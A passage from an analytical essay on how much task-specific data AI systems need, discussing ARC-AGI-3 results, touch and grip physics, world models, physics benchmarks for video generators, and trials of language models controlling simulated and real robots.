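ARC-AGI-3 adds to this evidence at a much larger scale. *Schema* (2026), the paper on Zeng and colleagues' harness, notes that successive levels recombine earlier rules into harder puzzles, so Astra's near-perfect scores mean that it could combine rules it had only just discovered. The games don't show how it learned to do this. It may have had a lot of practice combining things in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward correct ones.

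### Might the models have trained on similar games?

The earlier ARC tests show why this is a reasonable worry. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on these puzzles, the grids contained only numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, until hardly any test puzzle was really new.

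Some models' recent scores fit this explanation. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If it solved the puzzles through a general ability to learn new rules, we would expect it to do better on the games. But exploring a game may be harder than studying a page of examples, or the harness may have lowered this model's score too.

A developer could also generate large numbers of games. A footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this assurance doesn't cover the training data.

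The games also have to differ from each other, but ARC Prize's practical test of this is lenient. Two games count as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. If the separate programs are equally long, the games fail only when the combined program is no longer than either one alone. Two games could share a third of their rules and still pass easily.

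Even if a model had practised on thousands of made-up games of this kind, the 55 unpublished games would still be unseen tasks. Its success on them would be less impressive, though, and closer to what Baxter's mathematics predicts for new tasks from a familiar environment. Similarly, a household robot might train on thousands of plumbing jobs and then repair its first tap. Most householders would be satisfied with that, but it would be little evidence of whether the robot could learn to cook.

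Other games provide some evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, and people have written a great deal about the original.

### What is easier about a game

A player in ARC-AGI-3 can trust a single observation. If a key moves a block once, it will do so every time in the same situation. Tests on physical objects are less reliable. A nut may fail to turn because it has a left-hand thread, because limescale has stuck it, or because the robot's gripper slipped. If each trial gave a misleading answer one time in five, it would take nine trials and a majority vote to be right 98% of the time.

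The games also put no time limit on Astra's moves, whereas a burst pipe keeps leaking while a robot decides what to do. Most games let the player undo a move, and people could restart a level, but a robot can't undo shearing off a bolt.

Counting actions also favours a patient player in other ways. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, and the testers earned $5 for finishing a game however many presses they used, so they had good reason to try things quickly instead of thinking hard about each one. Astra's 51.7% saving in actions therefore probably reflects longer deliberation as well as better learning. Such deliberation would be valuable in a robot that could damage something with each action, but it is expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

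Of the grades of novelty, the games involve new goals and new combinations, and the player also has to discover the rules. They involve no new motions, since the only physical skill required is pressing seven buttons. Within those limits, the results are strong evidence that an AI system can succeed without task-specific data. Astra had no instructions, demonstrations or practice attempts for the 55 unpublished games, yet it solved nearly all of them at least as efficiently as people who had completed them.

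ARC Prize describes the result as a major milestone but doesn't call Astra an AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, the test will require systems to come up with new ideas, so it may not test how well they cope with noise, time pressure or mistakes they can't undo.

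## What text and video leave out about the physical world

Nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 games has weight or can slip, and critics of current AI say much the same of the text and video that models learn from. If they are right, a system could have read every plumbing manual and watched every repair video and still need a lot of physical practice before it could change a washer. The criticism combines several claims:

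- Skilled people cannot fully put their skill into words.
- Things that people find easy, such as picking up a glass, are hard for machines.
- A system that knows words only through other words has no connection to the things they stand for.
- Video records neither force nor touch, nor the commands that moved the hands in it.
- Watching does not show what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

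Any of these could be true without the others, and they have different consequences for how much task-specific data a machine would need.

### Words, skills and symbols

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He called this kind of knowledge tacit, and one of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn should vary inversely with the square of the speed, so a rider going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

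Polanyi was right about people, but a computer may be able to use a rule that a cyclist can't work out in time. People can also demonstrate many things they can't explain, so tacit knowledge limits what a machine can learn from text more than what it can learn by watching. A direct test would give one system written instructions for an unseen task and give an identical system the same instructions plus a few demonstrations. Any difference in their results would show how much the instructions had left out.

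In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought over a much shorter time, so people don't notice how difficult the older skills are. Official training times for jobs are therefore a poor guide to what will be hard for machines, because even a new cleaner already knows how to see and move around.

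The pattern still broadly holds, since the best AI systems beat most people at unfamiliar games while household robots remain unreliable. Apart from evolution, a shortage of data may partly explain why machines are worse at physical work, because the web contains billions of pages of writing but hardly any recordings of what fingers feel. If so, the gap should shrink as developers collect more data on movement and touch. If it stays wide, Moravec's evolutionary explanation will look stronger.

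In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. He concluded that at least some symbols need grounding, a connection through the senses to the things they stand for.

Language models have since done a great deal without this. Even Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who is sceptical of much current AI, writes that they succeeded without the grounding that everyone had expected them to need. The leading models now also learn from images, which connect the word "glass" to what glasses look like but not to how they feel when wet. Harnad's claim therefore holds in a weaker form, in which a word can be grounded in some respects and not others.

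A missing connection may not take long to add. The patients in India who gained their sight late soon learned, without training, to match what they saw to what they had felt. Researchers could test a machine similarly by giving it a touch sensor and measuring how much experience it needs before it can use the word "slippery" to choose the right grip.

### Lifting a glass

To lift a glass between thumb and finger, a person has to press hard enough for friction to hold it up. *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* gives the standard rule:

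minimum grip force = load force / coefficient of friction

When a thumb and finger lift a glass, the load force is the pull along the glass's surface, which comes from its weight, and the grip force is the push against that surface. A 0.3 kg glass weighs about 2.9 newtons (N), so the thumb and finger each support about 1.5 N. If the coefficient of friction is 0.6, each has to press with about 2.5 N. If soapy water lowers it to 0.2, each has to press with about 7.4 N. Videos of the two lifts could look the same, with the hand following the same path at the same speed. A robot that learned only the movement might drop the soapy glass.

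People solve this problem by touch. In *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, participants held a 200-gram object with an average force of 1.37 N when its surface was sandpaper and 2.68 N when it was rayon, which is more slippery. People normally press only slightly harder than necessary, and *The influence of visual and haptic material information on early grasping force* attributes this precision to nerves in the fingertips.

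Looking at a surface is not a reliable substitute for touching it. *The role of friction on skin wetness perception during dynamic interactions* explains that a film of liquid can act as a lubricant. But at low forces, friction is highest when the skin is moderately moist, so very dry fingers also slip more easily.

A robot could avoid measuring friction by squeezing everything with 8 N, which would probably suit a sturdy tumbler but would crush a berry. It could instead grip a glass lightly, lift it a few millimetres and squeeze harder if it slipped. The robot could work out this method from general knowledge about friction, so it wouldn't need earlier practice with glasses. But it would need to notice the slip and react in time, which people do largely through touch.

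### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025), whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, makes the most detailed case that robots need touch data. At the time, the robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on videos of people doing chores. They hoped that enough video would improve robots' dexterity the way large datasets had improved speech recognition, image labelling and language processing.

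Brooks replies that those successes depended on how engineers had prepared the data. Speech recognition systems usually learn from short slices of sound divided into frequency bands rather than from raw sound. Telephone engineers developed the techniques for doing this to keep the parts of speech a listener needs. Image systems start with pixels arranged in a grid, and many use a network that recognises a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Language models start with pieces of written words, and writing is an old technology for sending language to people elsewhere. In all three cases, people had already worked out how to record the signal, store it and reproduce it for someone else.

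Nobody has done this for touch, and Brooks argues that touch is too complicated to ignore. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and biologists have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles measure stretch and force.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

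Brooks also doubts that developers are teaching robots the right thing. They train policies that react directly to what the robot senses, but he thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He concludes that visual data alone can't teach dexterity, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do the humanoid makers he criticises.

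The match videos support a weaker conclusion than his. The woman lit the match with numb fingers, presumably after very little practice, so fingertip touch made the task faster but wasn't necessary. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, though, so the videos don't show that sight alone is enough.

His argument about preparing data also has exceptions. Later image models called vision transformers dropped much of the built-in structure he describes and still did well when they had enough training data. Some touch sensors photograph a soft surface from the inside as it presses against something, which turns touch into images that existing methods can handle. These sensors still have drawbacks, including soft surfaces that wear out.

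The strongest evidence against Brooks's view came from tasks set by his colleague Benjie Holson, whose criticisms of robot training data Brooks quotes at length. In September 2025, Holson proposed 15 household challenges for humanoids, chosen partly because he expected them to need better touch and precision. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a robot from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including spreading peanut butter and washing windows. The robot had no force sensors. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

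This is good evidence that many household tasks don't require a sense of touch. But a person first steered the robot through each task hundreds of times, so it doesn't show that a robot can do them without task-specific data. Nor does it show that videos of people would have been enough, because the recordings included the robot's actions. Holson adds that the robot might fail with a different sock, table or lighting, and that each step toward handling such changes seems to need about ten times as much data.

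### How much force a camera can see

Holson attributes the robot's success to a camera near the fingers, which can detect forces indirectly through "how everything smushes." For example, a knife bends when it presses on bread, and the bread gives way. Other researchers have measured how much these visual clues reveal about force.

In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a gripper with soft fingers that visibly bend under load. They pressed it against 19 fixtures mounted on a force sensor and trained a model on 47.5 minutes of the recordings to estimate force from pictures of the fingers. In new recordings, the model's average error was 0.91 N, compared with 4.20 N for an estimate based on the current in the gripper's motor.

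They then recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks and used the model to label every moment with a force. A policy trained on these recordings proposed actions and predicted the force each would produce. At each step, the robot considered 32 proposals and carried out the one whose predicted force was closest to a target. The table compares this method with carrying out a single proposal from the same policy, in 15 trials per task.

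| Task | Single proposal | Chosen by force |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting an empty drinks can | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| Picking a berry | 0% | 73.3% |
| Tilting a metal plate upright | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 26.7% | 73.3% |

An error of 0.91 N is small compared with the 4.9 N difference between the dry glass and the soapy one. However, the bending fingers show how hard the gripper is pressing, not how hard it needs to. Chen and colleagues took the target force for each task from its demonstrations. For future work, they suggest inferring an object's properties instead, as the 2024 system DeliGrasp does with a language model. Chen and colleagues' system also doesn't correct its grip during a task if the force turns out to be wrong.

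Each task had its own demonstrations, but the same 47.5 minutes of force recordings served all four tasks. A developer could therefore teach a robot what force looks like once for each type of gripper, instead of again for each new task.

The method can also work with new objects. *A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System* (Zuo, Yang and Chua, 2026) combines a depth camera with a mechanical model of soft fingers and reports a typical error of 0.48 N over a whole grasp. *EgoPHI* (2026) estimates forces from first-person images of human hands holding solid and jointed objects. Earlier work had mostly dealt with hands pressing on flat surfaces. If these estimates become accurate, videos of people doing chores would be more useful for training than Brooks expects.

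Ordinary video doesn't measure force, but it often contains clues about it, especially when something soft bends. There are fewer clues when a steel spanner turns a brass nut. Researchers could test whether robots need touch by giving two robots with cameras the same training, adding touch sensors to only one, and having both lift dry and soapy glasses that look alike. If the robot with only a camera dropped no more glasses than the other, touch would be unnecessary for this kind of task.

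### LeCun and Li on language and video

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, blames the way models learn rather than a shortage of data. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that making language models larger would not lead to human-level AI. He considers these models useful, but Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that he answered "Absolutely no" when an investor in his company AMI Labs asked whether they would lead to human-level intelligence.

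His main complaint is that these models don't predict the consequences of their actions. In a lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous. He wants systems to plan with world models.

Unlike Brooks, LeCun thinks visual data could supply most of what such a system needs. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his estimate that the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. His figure is close to the LessWrong essay's estimate for a child's eyes, and Byrnes's example of blind people counts against both comparisons. A child also chooses where to look and what to push, which someone watching a video can't do.

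LeCun rejects the usual way of learning from video, which is to predict every pixel of the next frame. When a glass hits the floor, nobody can predict where each fragment will go, so a video generator has to invent the details. His alternative, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), turns each scene into a more abstract description and predicts only the next description, which might amount to "the glass is in pieces".

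Invented details can be harmless, since a plan to keep the glass from falling doesn't depend on where the fragments would land. But inventing them wastes computation, and a convincing picture can hide real errors. To decide between the two approaches, researchers could train a model of each kind on the same videos and compare how well they predict the outcomes of actions.

Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and co-founded World Labs, described language models as "wordsmiths in the dark" in November 2025. In *From Words to Worlds*, she argues that AI needs world models that can generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, including gestures and actions, and predict what an action will change. She thinks internet images and videos can provide most of the training data, with simulated scenes, depth measurements and touch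 as important supplements. Her position is therefore between LeCun's and Brooks's.

Some of Li's evidence is out of date. She wrote that the best models of the time couldn't get through mazes and rarely beat chance at judging distance, orientation or size. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra was finding its way through a maze-like game, although the maze was on a flat grid.

In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) cites Li and LeCun for two common objections to letting language models control robots, and says these limitations "are starting to melt away" with models such as Astra and Claude Fable. He bases this on early demonstrations and says dedicated robot systems still perform much better. The language models he describes also learn from images and other material. Their success would count against the claim that models of this general kind can't acquire physical competence, but not against the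 claim that text alone is insufficient.

### Generated videos that look right

A video generator has to predict what happens next in order to draw it, so its videos are some evidence of what a model can learn about physics by watching. It is hard to tell whether a video is physically correct or merely convincing, and researchers have tried several ways to distinguish the two.

One way to check the physics in generated videos is to ask experts to look for mistakes. For *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts compared videos from five leading generators with what should happen physically, and marked when each error occurred and what kind it was. They found at least one error in 83.3% of videos shown from an onlooker's viewpoint and in 93.5% of first-person videos. The first-person figure matters for robots, whose cameras film their own hands at work. But these percentages don't distinguish a video with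 one error from a video with ten, and experts miss errors that look natural.

Another way to test a video generator is to compare its output with film of a real experiment. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) revises a test based on 66 experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck. The generator gets a starting picture and a description, and produces the next five seconds of video. The score depends on how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move, and in the pictures themselves. The experimenters filmed each experiment twice, and a score of 100 means the generated video matches the first film as well as the second film does.

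With the improved prompts, the six generators scored between 25.3 and 34.8. Some of their errors had little to do with physics. Of the 198 original descriptions, 69 were unclear, and rewriting the prompts raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the model stopped moving the camera. The low scores show that these videos are poor predictions of particular events, but a generator can lose points for an outcome that is physically possible and differs from the film.

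Measuring objects in the video and comparing the measurements with a physical law avoids this problem. *PVBench* (2026) measures generated videos in 46 respects, partly to avoid relying on a judge's general impression. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set of scenes for tests that range from general impressions to exact measurements. The table illustrates its five levels with questions about falling balls, but the scores are averages over six areas of physics, including fluids and optics. Some averages for the open models, which anyone can download, are calculated from the published results.

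| Question | Two commercial models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Does a released ball fall? (out of 5) | 3.41 | 2.53 |
| In a second video, does a ball released from higher up land later? (out of 1) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| When two balls fall together, does the lower one land first? (out of 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Does one ball fall four times as far in twice the time? (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Do the fall times of two balls fit the distances they fall? (out of 1) | 0.67 | 0.43 |

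The last two questions give credit for near misses, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. If a ball should fall four times as far but falls only three times as far, the score is 0.75. An average of 0.76 means the measurements are typically off by about a quarter. A viewer might not notice an error of that size, but it could make a robot miss a catch.

The commercial models, MiniMax-H3 and Seedance 2.5, also made different objects behave too much alike in about three-quarters of the videos. If one ball should take twice as long to fall as another, at the median error the slower ball would take only about 12% longer in a MiniMax-H3 video and 26% longer in a Seedance 2.5 video.

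These results support LeCun's warning that generators invent plausible details, but they don't show how much a model could learn from video. Companies train generators mainly to make attractive clips, and a model might predict correctly that a glass will fall while drawing the fall badly. The difference between the commercial and open models also suggests that the errors don't come from a fixed limit on learning from video.

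### Predicting a chain reaction from a picture

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can answer questions about a scene without drawing it. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 of them on predicting the result of a chain reaction. Each picture shows a simple two-dimensional scene in which someone pushes a ball that sets off dominoes, pendulums, seesaws or similar devices. The model has to say which people in the scene will be killed, and a physics simulator provides the correct answer.

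The test uses 427 pairs of nearly identical pictures to distinguish correct predictions from merely plausible ones. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one end of a seesaw that has spikes above a person. If the counterweight on the other end is 1.25 squares wide, the seesaw tips and the person dies, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. A model that always predicts that the chain reaction will continue would get the second picture wrong.

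Without help, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did best on the full test. They were right 75% of the time about the person whose fate differed between the two pictures, compared with 50% for guessing, and they got every detail of both pictures right in about 40% of pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and 16% on the same two measures. Four Claude models were also overconfident. When they put the probability of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, they were right only about 60% of the time.

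Ferrara then gave the models increasingly specific hints. Telling three Claude models which part of the scene mattered helped one substantially and the other two only a little. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates made little difference, so misreading the picture wasn't the main problem. But when the hint set out the calculation and the required numbers, the leading models answered correctly about that person between 80% and 92% of the time.

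This partly supports the reply that text contains a lot of physical knowledge. The models could usually apply the physics once someone had chosen the calculation, but they often didn't choose it themselves. The hints did more than remind the models of what they knew, because they also supplied facts that a still picture doesn't show, such as how fast a ball was moving when it reached a ledge. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. The language models it tested did badly on simple questions, such as whether something floats, until each question came with two solved examples.

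Multimodal models made similar mistakes when predicting billiard shots in *BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They tended to predict no collision when the outcome was hard to work out.

These failures may matter less for ordinary chores than you'd expect from the scores. Ferrara chose scenes in which a tiny change reverses the outcome, and didn't test people, who might also struggle to judge the seesaw by eye. The models also couldn't freely write and run a simulation, although writing programs helped Astra to solve games. A person repairing a tap can check the result of each step, so they rarely have to predict five events from a single glance.

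Researchers could check whether text contains enough physical knowledge by repeating the test, giving the models programming tools and all the necessary measurements without telling them which calculation to do. If the models still failed, they would be missing the skill of choosing what to calculate. Success would leave only the problem of getting the measurements, which cameras and sensors would have to provide.

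### Watching and acting

Even a model that predicts ordinary events perfectly could be wrong about what its own actions would do. Suppose a model is trained on 100 videos of people lifting dry glasses and 100 of people lifting soapy ones, but the soap isn't visible. The people with dry glasses squeeze gently and drop one of the 100, while the people with soapy glasses squeeze hard and drop five. Because the hard squeezes come with more drops, the model might incorrectly predict that squeezing harder makes people more likely to drop a glass.

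Statisticians distinguish between two probabilities here:

p(drop | squeeze hard) and p(drop | do(squeeze hard))

Videos of people lifting soapy glasses can show how often the glasses fall when people happen to squeeze hard. To plan its grip, a robot needs to know how often they would fall if someone squeezed harder and changed nothing else. These two rates differ because the soap affects both how hard people squeeze and the chance of a drop. More videos of the same kind wouldn't help, but lifting the same glass several times with different grip forces would.

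Watching can still reveal causes in many cases. If the soap is visible, the model can compare soapy glasses only with other soapy glasses. It could also learn from a physics textbook that pressing harder increases friction. So watching is not enough mainly where something hidden influences both what people do and what happens next.

The second question in the PhysQ2QBench table tests this ability in a simple way, by changing one condition and checking whether the outcome changes correctly. The commercial models' average of 0.69 shows that video training can teach a model something about the effects of changes. They did much worse with light than with falling objects, and often failed to move a reflected ray when the incoming ray moved. However, this test changes the starting scene, not a robot's actions. A harder test would ask a model about actions that people in videos seldom take, such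 as picking up a soapy glass with a loose grip, and then check its answers with a real robot.

A robot can also learn what its own actions do without practising the job it will later do. It could spend some hours moving its arm and touching things while recording its commands and camera images. This would teach it which command produces which visible change. It could then use what it had learned from videos to decide which changes to make, and choose commands to produce them.

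Researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, used this approach for V-JEPA 2 (2025). They trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements of objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

Simulation can provide actions too, and it lets a robot try the same situation twice with different forces. In July 2026, Li's company bought SceniX, a robot simulation company. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses whether training robots requires a fundamentally different approach from training language models. But a simulator only helps with forces that its makers have modelled well, and limescale on an old brass nut is harder to model than a falling ball.

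If a small amount of such data is enough, a robot will need experience with its own body but not with every task. The best test would be to give a robot some general practice with its arm and gripper, exclude all recordings of a particular job from its training data, and then have it try that job. Success at a new combination of known steps would show that the robot can act on what it learned by watching. Only a job that needs a new kind of contact, such as loosening a stuck nut without damaging the pipe, would show whether its knowledge of forces also carries over.

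## Language models given control of robots

Putting a general model in charge of a robot is a direct way to test its physical competence. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. SayCan's language model could break up a job such as cleaning a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", but other software had to produce the movements. A year later, Google trained a model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could produce the movements itself. It became the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Recent trials leave out the demonstrations and have an ordinary language model control the robot.

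Most physical tasks fall into the hardest grades of novelty for a language model that has never moved a robot arm. It has read about putting plates on stoves, but both the body and the motions are new to it.

### How Anthropic tested twelve models

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models from five companies on a range of simulated bodies. The simplest were a pendulum that has to be kept upright, a one-legged hopper and a pair of pinball flippers. The others were a robot arm in a kitchen, the four-legged Unitree Go2, and the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The team also ran some trials on a real Go2.

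They gave the models four kinds of control, though not all four for every body:

- In direct control, the model chooses each force or small movement itself.
- In programmatic control, it writes a program that reads the sensors and moves the robot.
- In reinforcement learning supervision, it designs the training for a new policy, including the reward, and the policy then controls the robot.
- In policy control, it gives high-level commands to a policy that somebody has already trained to handle the joints.

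Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so a real robot would have fallen before the first command arrived. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model generated each command. They didn't do this for the arm, which is bolted down and can safely stay idle between commands.

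### Moving the joints directly

The robot arm had to do 40 household tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but not the positions of the objects. Each model had 200 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 attempts. Newer models did get further before they failed. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reached and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4.

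The legged robots were harder to control. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, although the simulator waited for every command. Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced by direct control but couldn't get it to its feet. Writing programs to control the robots worked better than direct control. Several models wrote programs that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance.

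These failures count less against the models than they seem to, because people don't consciously control their joints either. Someone who had to type in a force for each of 29 joints, dozens of times a second, would probably fall over too, even if the clock stopped between entries. Human walking depends on reflexes and years of childhood practice, so it seems fairer to test a language model on a robot that comes with a walking policy. Such a policy takes a lot of training, but that training is for controlling a body, and it helps with every later errand without being specific to any of them.

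With a pretrained walking policy, the models could steer the simulated Go2 on simple tasks, such as walking to a marked table. Mythos Preview did best, with 54 points out of 100 over eleven navigation tasks. The models mostly failed when they had to keep track of where the robot was.

### A new game and repeated attempts

Balancing a pendulum is a standard exercise, so the models' training data probably contains many solutions. Berman and colleagues therefore invented a game called TwinFlipper that no model could have been trained on. The player controls a set of flippers and tries to keep a ball above a certain height for as long as possible. Slamming the ball upward works to some extent, but gentle, controlled bounces work much better.

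Every model played TwinFlipper badly when controlling it directly. Newer Claude models did better than older ones when they could write a program, and GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

On TwinFlipper and the pendulum, old and new Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts, with the two oldest very slightly ahead on average. The newer models did better on later attempts because they were better at changing their approach after a failure. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum were good.

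The newer models learned more from trying the task, but mostly didn't start with more usable knowledge of it. Their practice still counts as task-specific data, though nobody had to demonstrate anything. Other researchers have reported a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, none of twelve leading models could match the reliability of human-written robot programs in a single attempt, but further attempts and other aids closed the gap. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) also replaces demonstrations with repeated trials. This approach suits a simulator, where failures do little harm, but not work on a gas main.

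The models' learning also generalized poorly. In one navigation task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to list every command in advance, without a camera to help it correct mistakes. Most models failed without practice. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and others needed several. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished a longer course, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

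They also deleted most of each arm trial's record during the trial, keeping only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve. This significantly worsened the results of only Opus 4.6. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, better memory raised scores greatly, perhaps because players must discover rules and reuse them many moves later.

Memory seems to matter in some later robot trials. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes tests on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts tried, but in only two when it ran without its history. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed movement.

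### Supervising a trained robot model

Berman and colleagues also paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA trained on robot data. MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

On the 40 standard tasks, every language model did far better with MolmoAct's help than alone, but every pairing did worse than MolmoAct by itself. The pairing with Mythos Preview fell further short than those with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because Mythos Preview overruled MolmoAct too often, sometimes when the proposed movement would have worked.

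The comparison changes when the VLA can't do the task. Berman and colleagues created three new tasks in scenes from the benchmark, and MolmoAct failed at all three in every baseline trial. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 improved the results slightly, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. The older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as before, even though the proposals were now wrong.

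Because the scenes were familiar, the new tasks probably involved new goals or new combinations but few new motions. Mythos Preview seems to have supplied the understanding of the new instruction that MolmoAct lacked, while MolmoAct still contributed useful movements. This is direct evidence that general knowledge can replace some task-specific data, but it is limited because each model made only 36 attempts.

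### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model helps people who are new to robotics. In August 2025, eight such employees spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Four of them, chosen at random, formed a team that could use Claude. Both teams began by steering the dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write software to drive it, and finally make it find and fetch the ball on its own.

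The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team believed some incorrect advice on the internet, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team's robot dog fetched the ball by itself.

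There were only two teams, so much of the difference could be due to who was on them. Claude's help didn't prevent basic mistakes. The team that used it told its robot dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy reported in *Project Fetch* that they had given the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361.

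Opus 4.7 still failed to bring the ball back. It could get the robot dog behind the ball and in position to push it home, but it controlled the pushes badly. The dog's body was good enough for the task, since the volunteers could steer it by hand to nudge the ball home after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made it fetch the ball autonomously. Slow output probably wasn't the main obstacle either, because a program can react quickly however long a model took to write it.

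The large difference in time is mostly evidence of programming ability. Connecting to a camera and detecting a ball in a picture are software problems, and the web has a lot of advice on both, though some of it is wrong. Opus 4.7 worked out how to use an unfamiliar device in minutes, which would be valuable in an AGI that has to move between bodies, but it didn't show that it could control the contact between the robot's leg and the ball.

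### Isola's argument and the trials of GPT-6 Astra

If Isola was right in September 2026 that the old limits on language models as robot controllers are receding, the data developers need would change greatly. Developers now usually fit a separate model to each type of robot, but a general model running in a data centre could control any internet-connected robot after a software update. Isola concedes that thinking time and internet delays still slow these models down. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student whom Williams interviewed, adds that a robot would still need a small model on board in case the connection fails.

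Isola's evidence includes the study by Berman and colleagues and work by two young companies, Waddle Labs and Robocurve. Waddle Labs uses language models to split a goal into parts, write control programs, call VLAs and check the outcome. The company directory Extruct says this produces a working policy in about 20 minutes, but that figure means little without a success rate.

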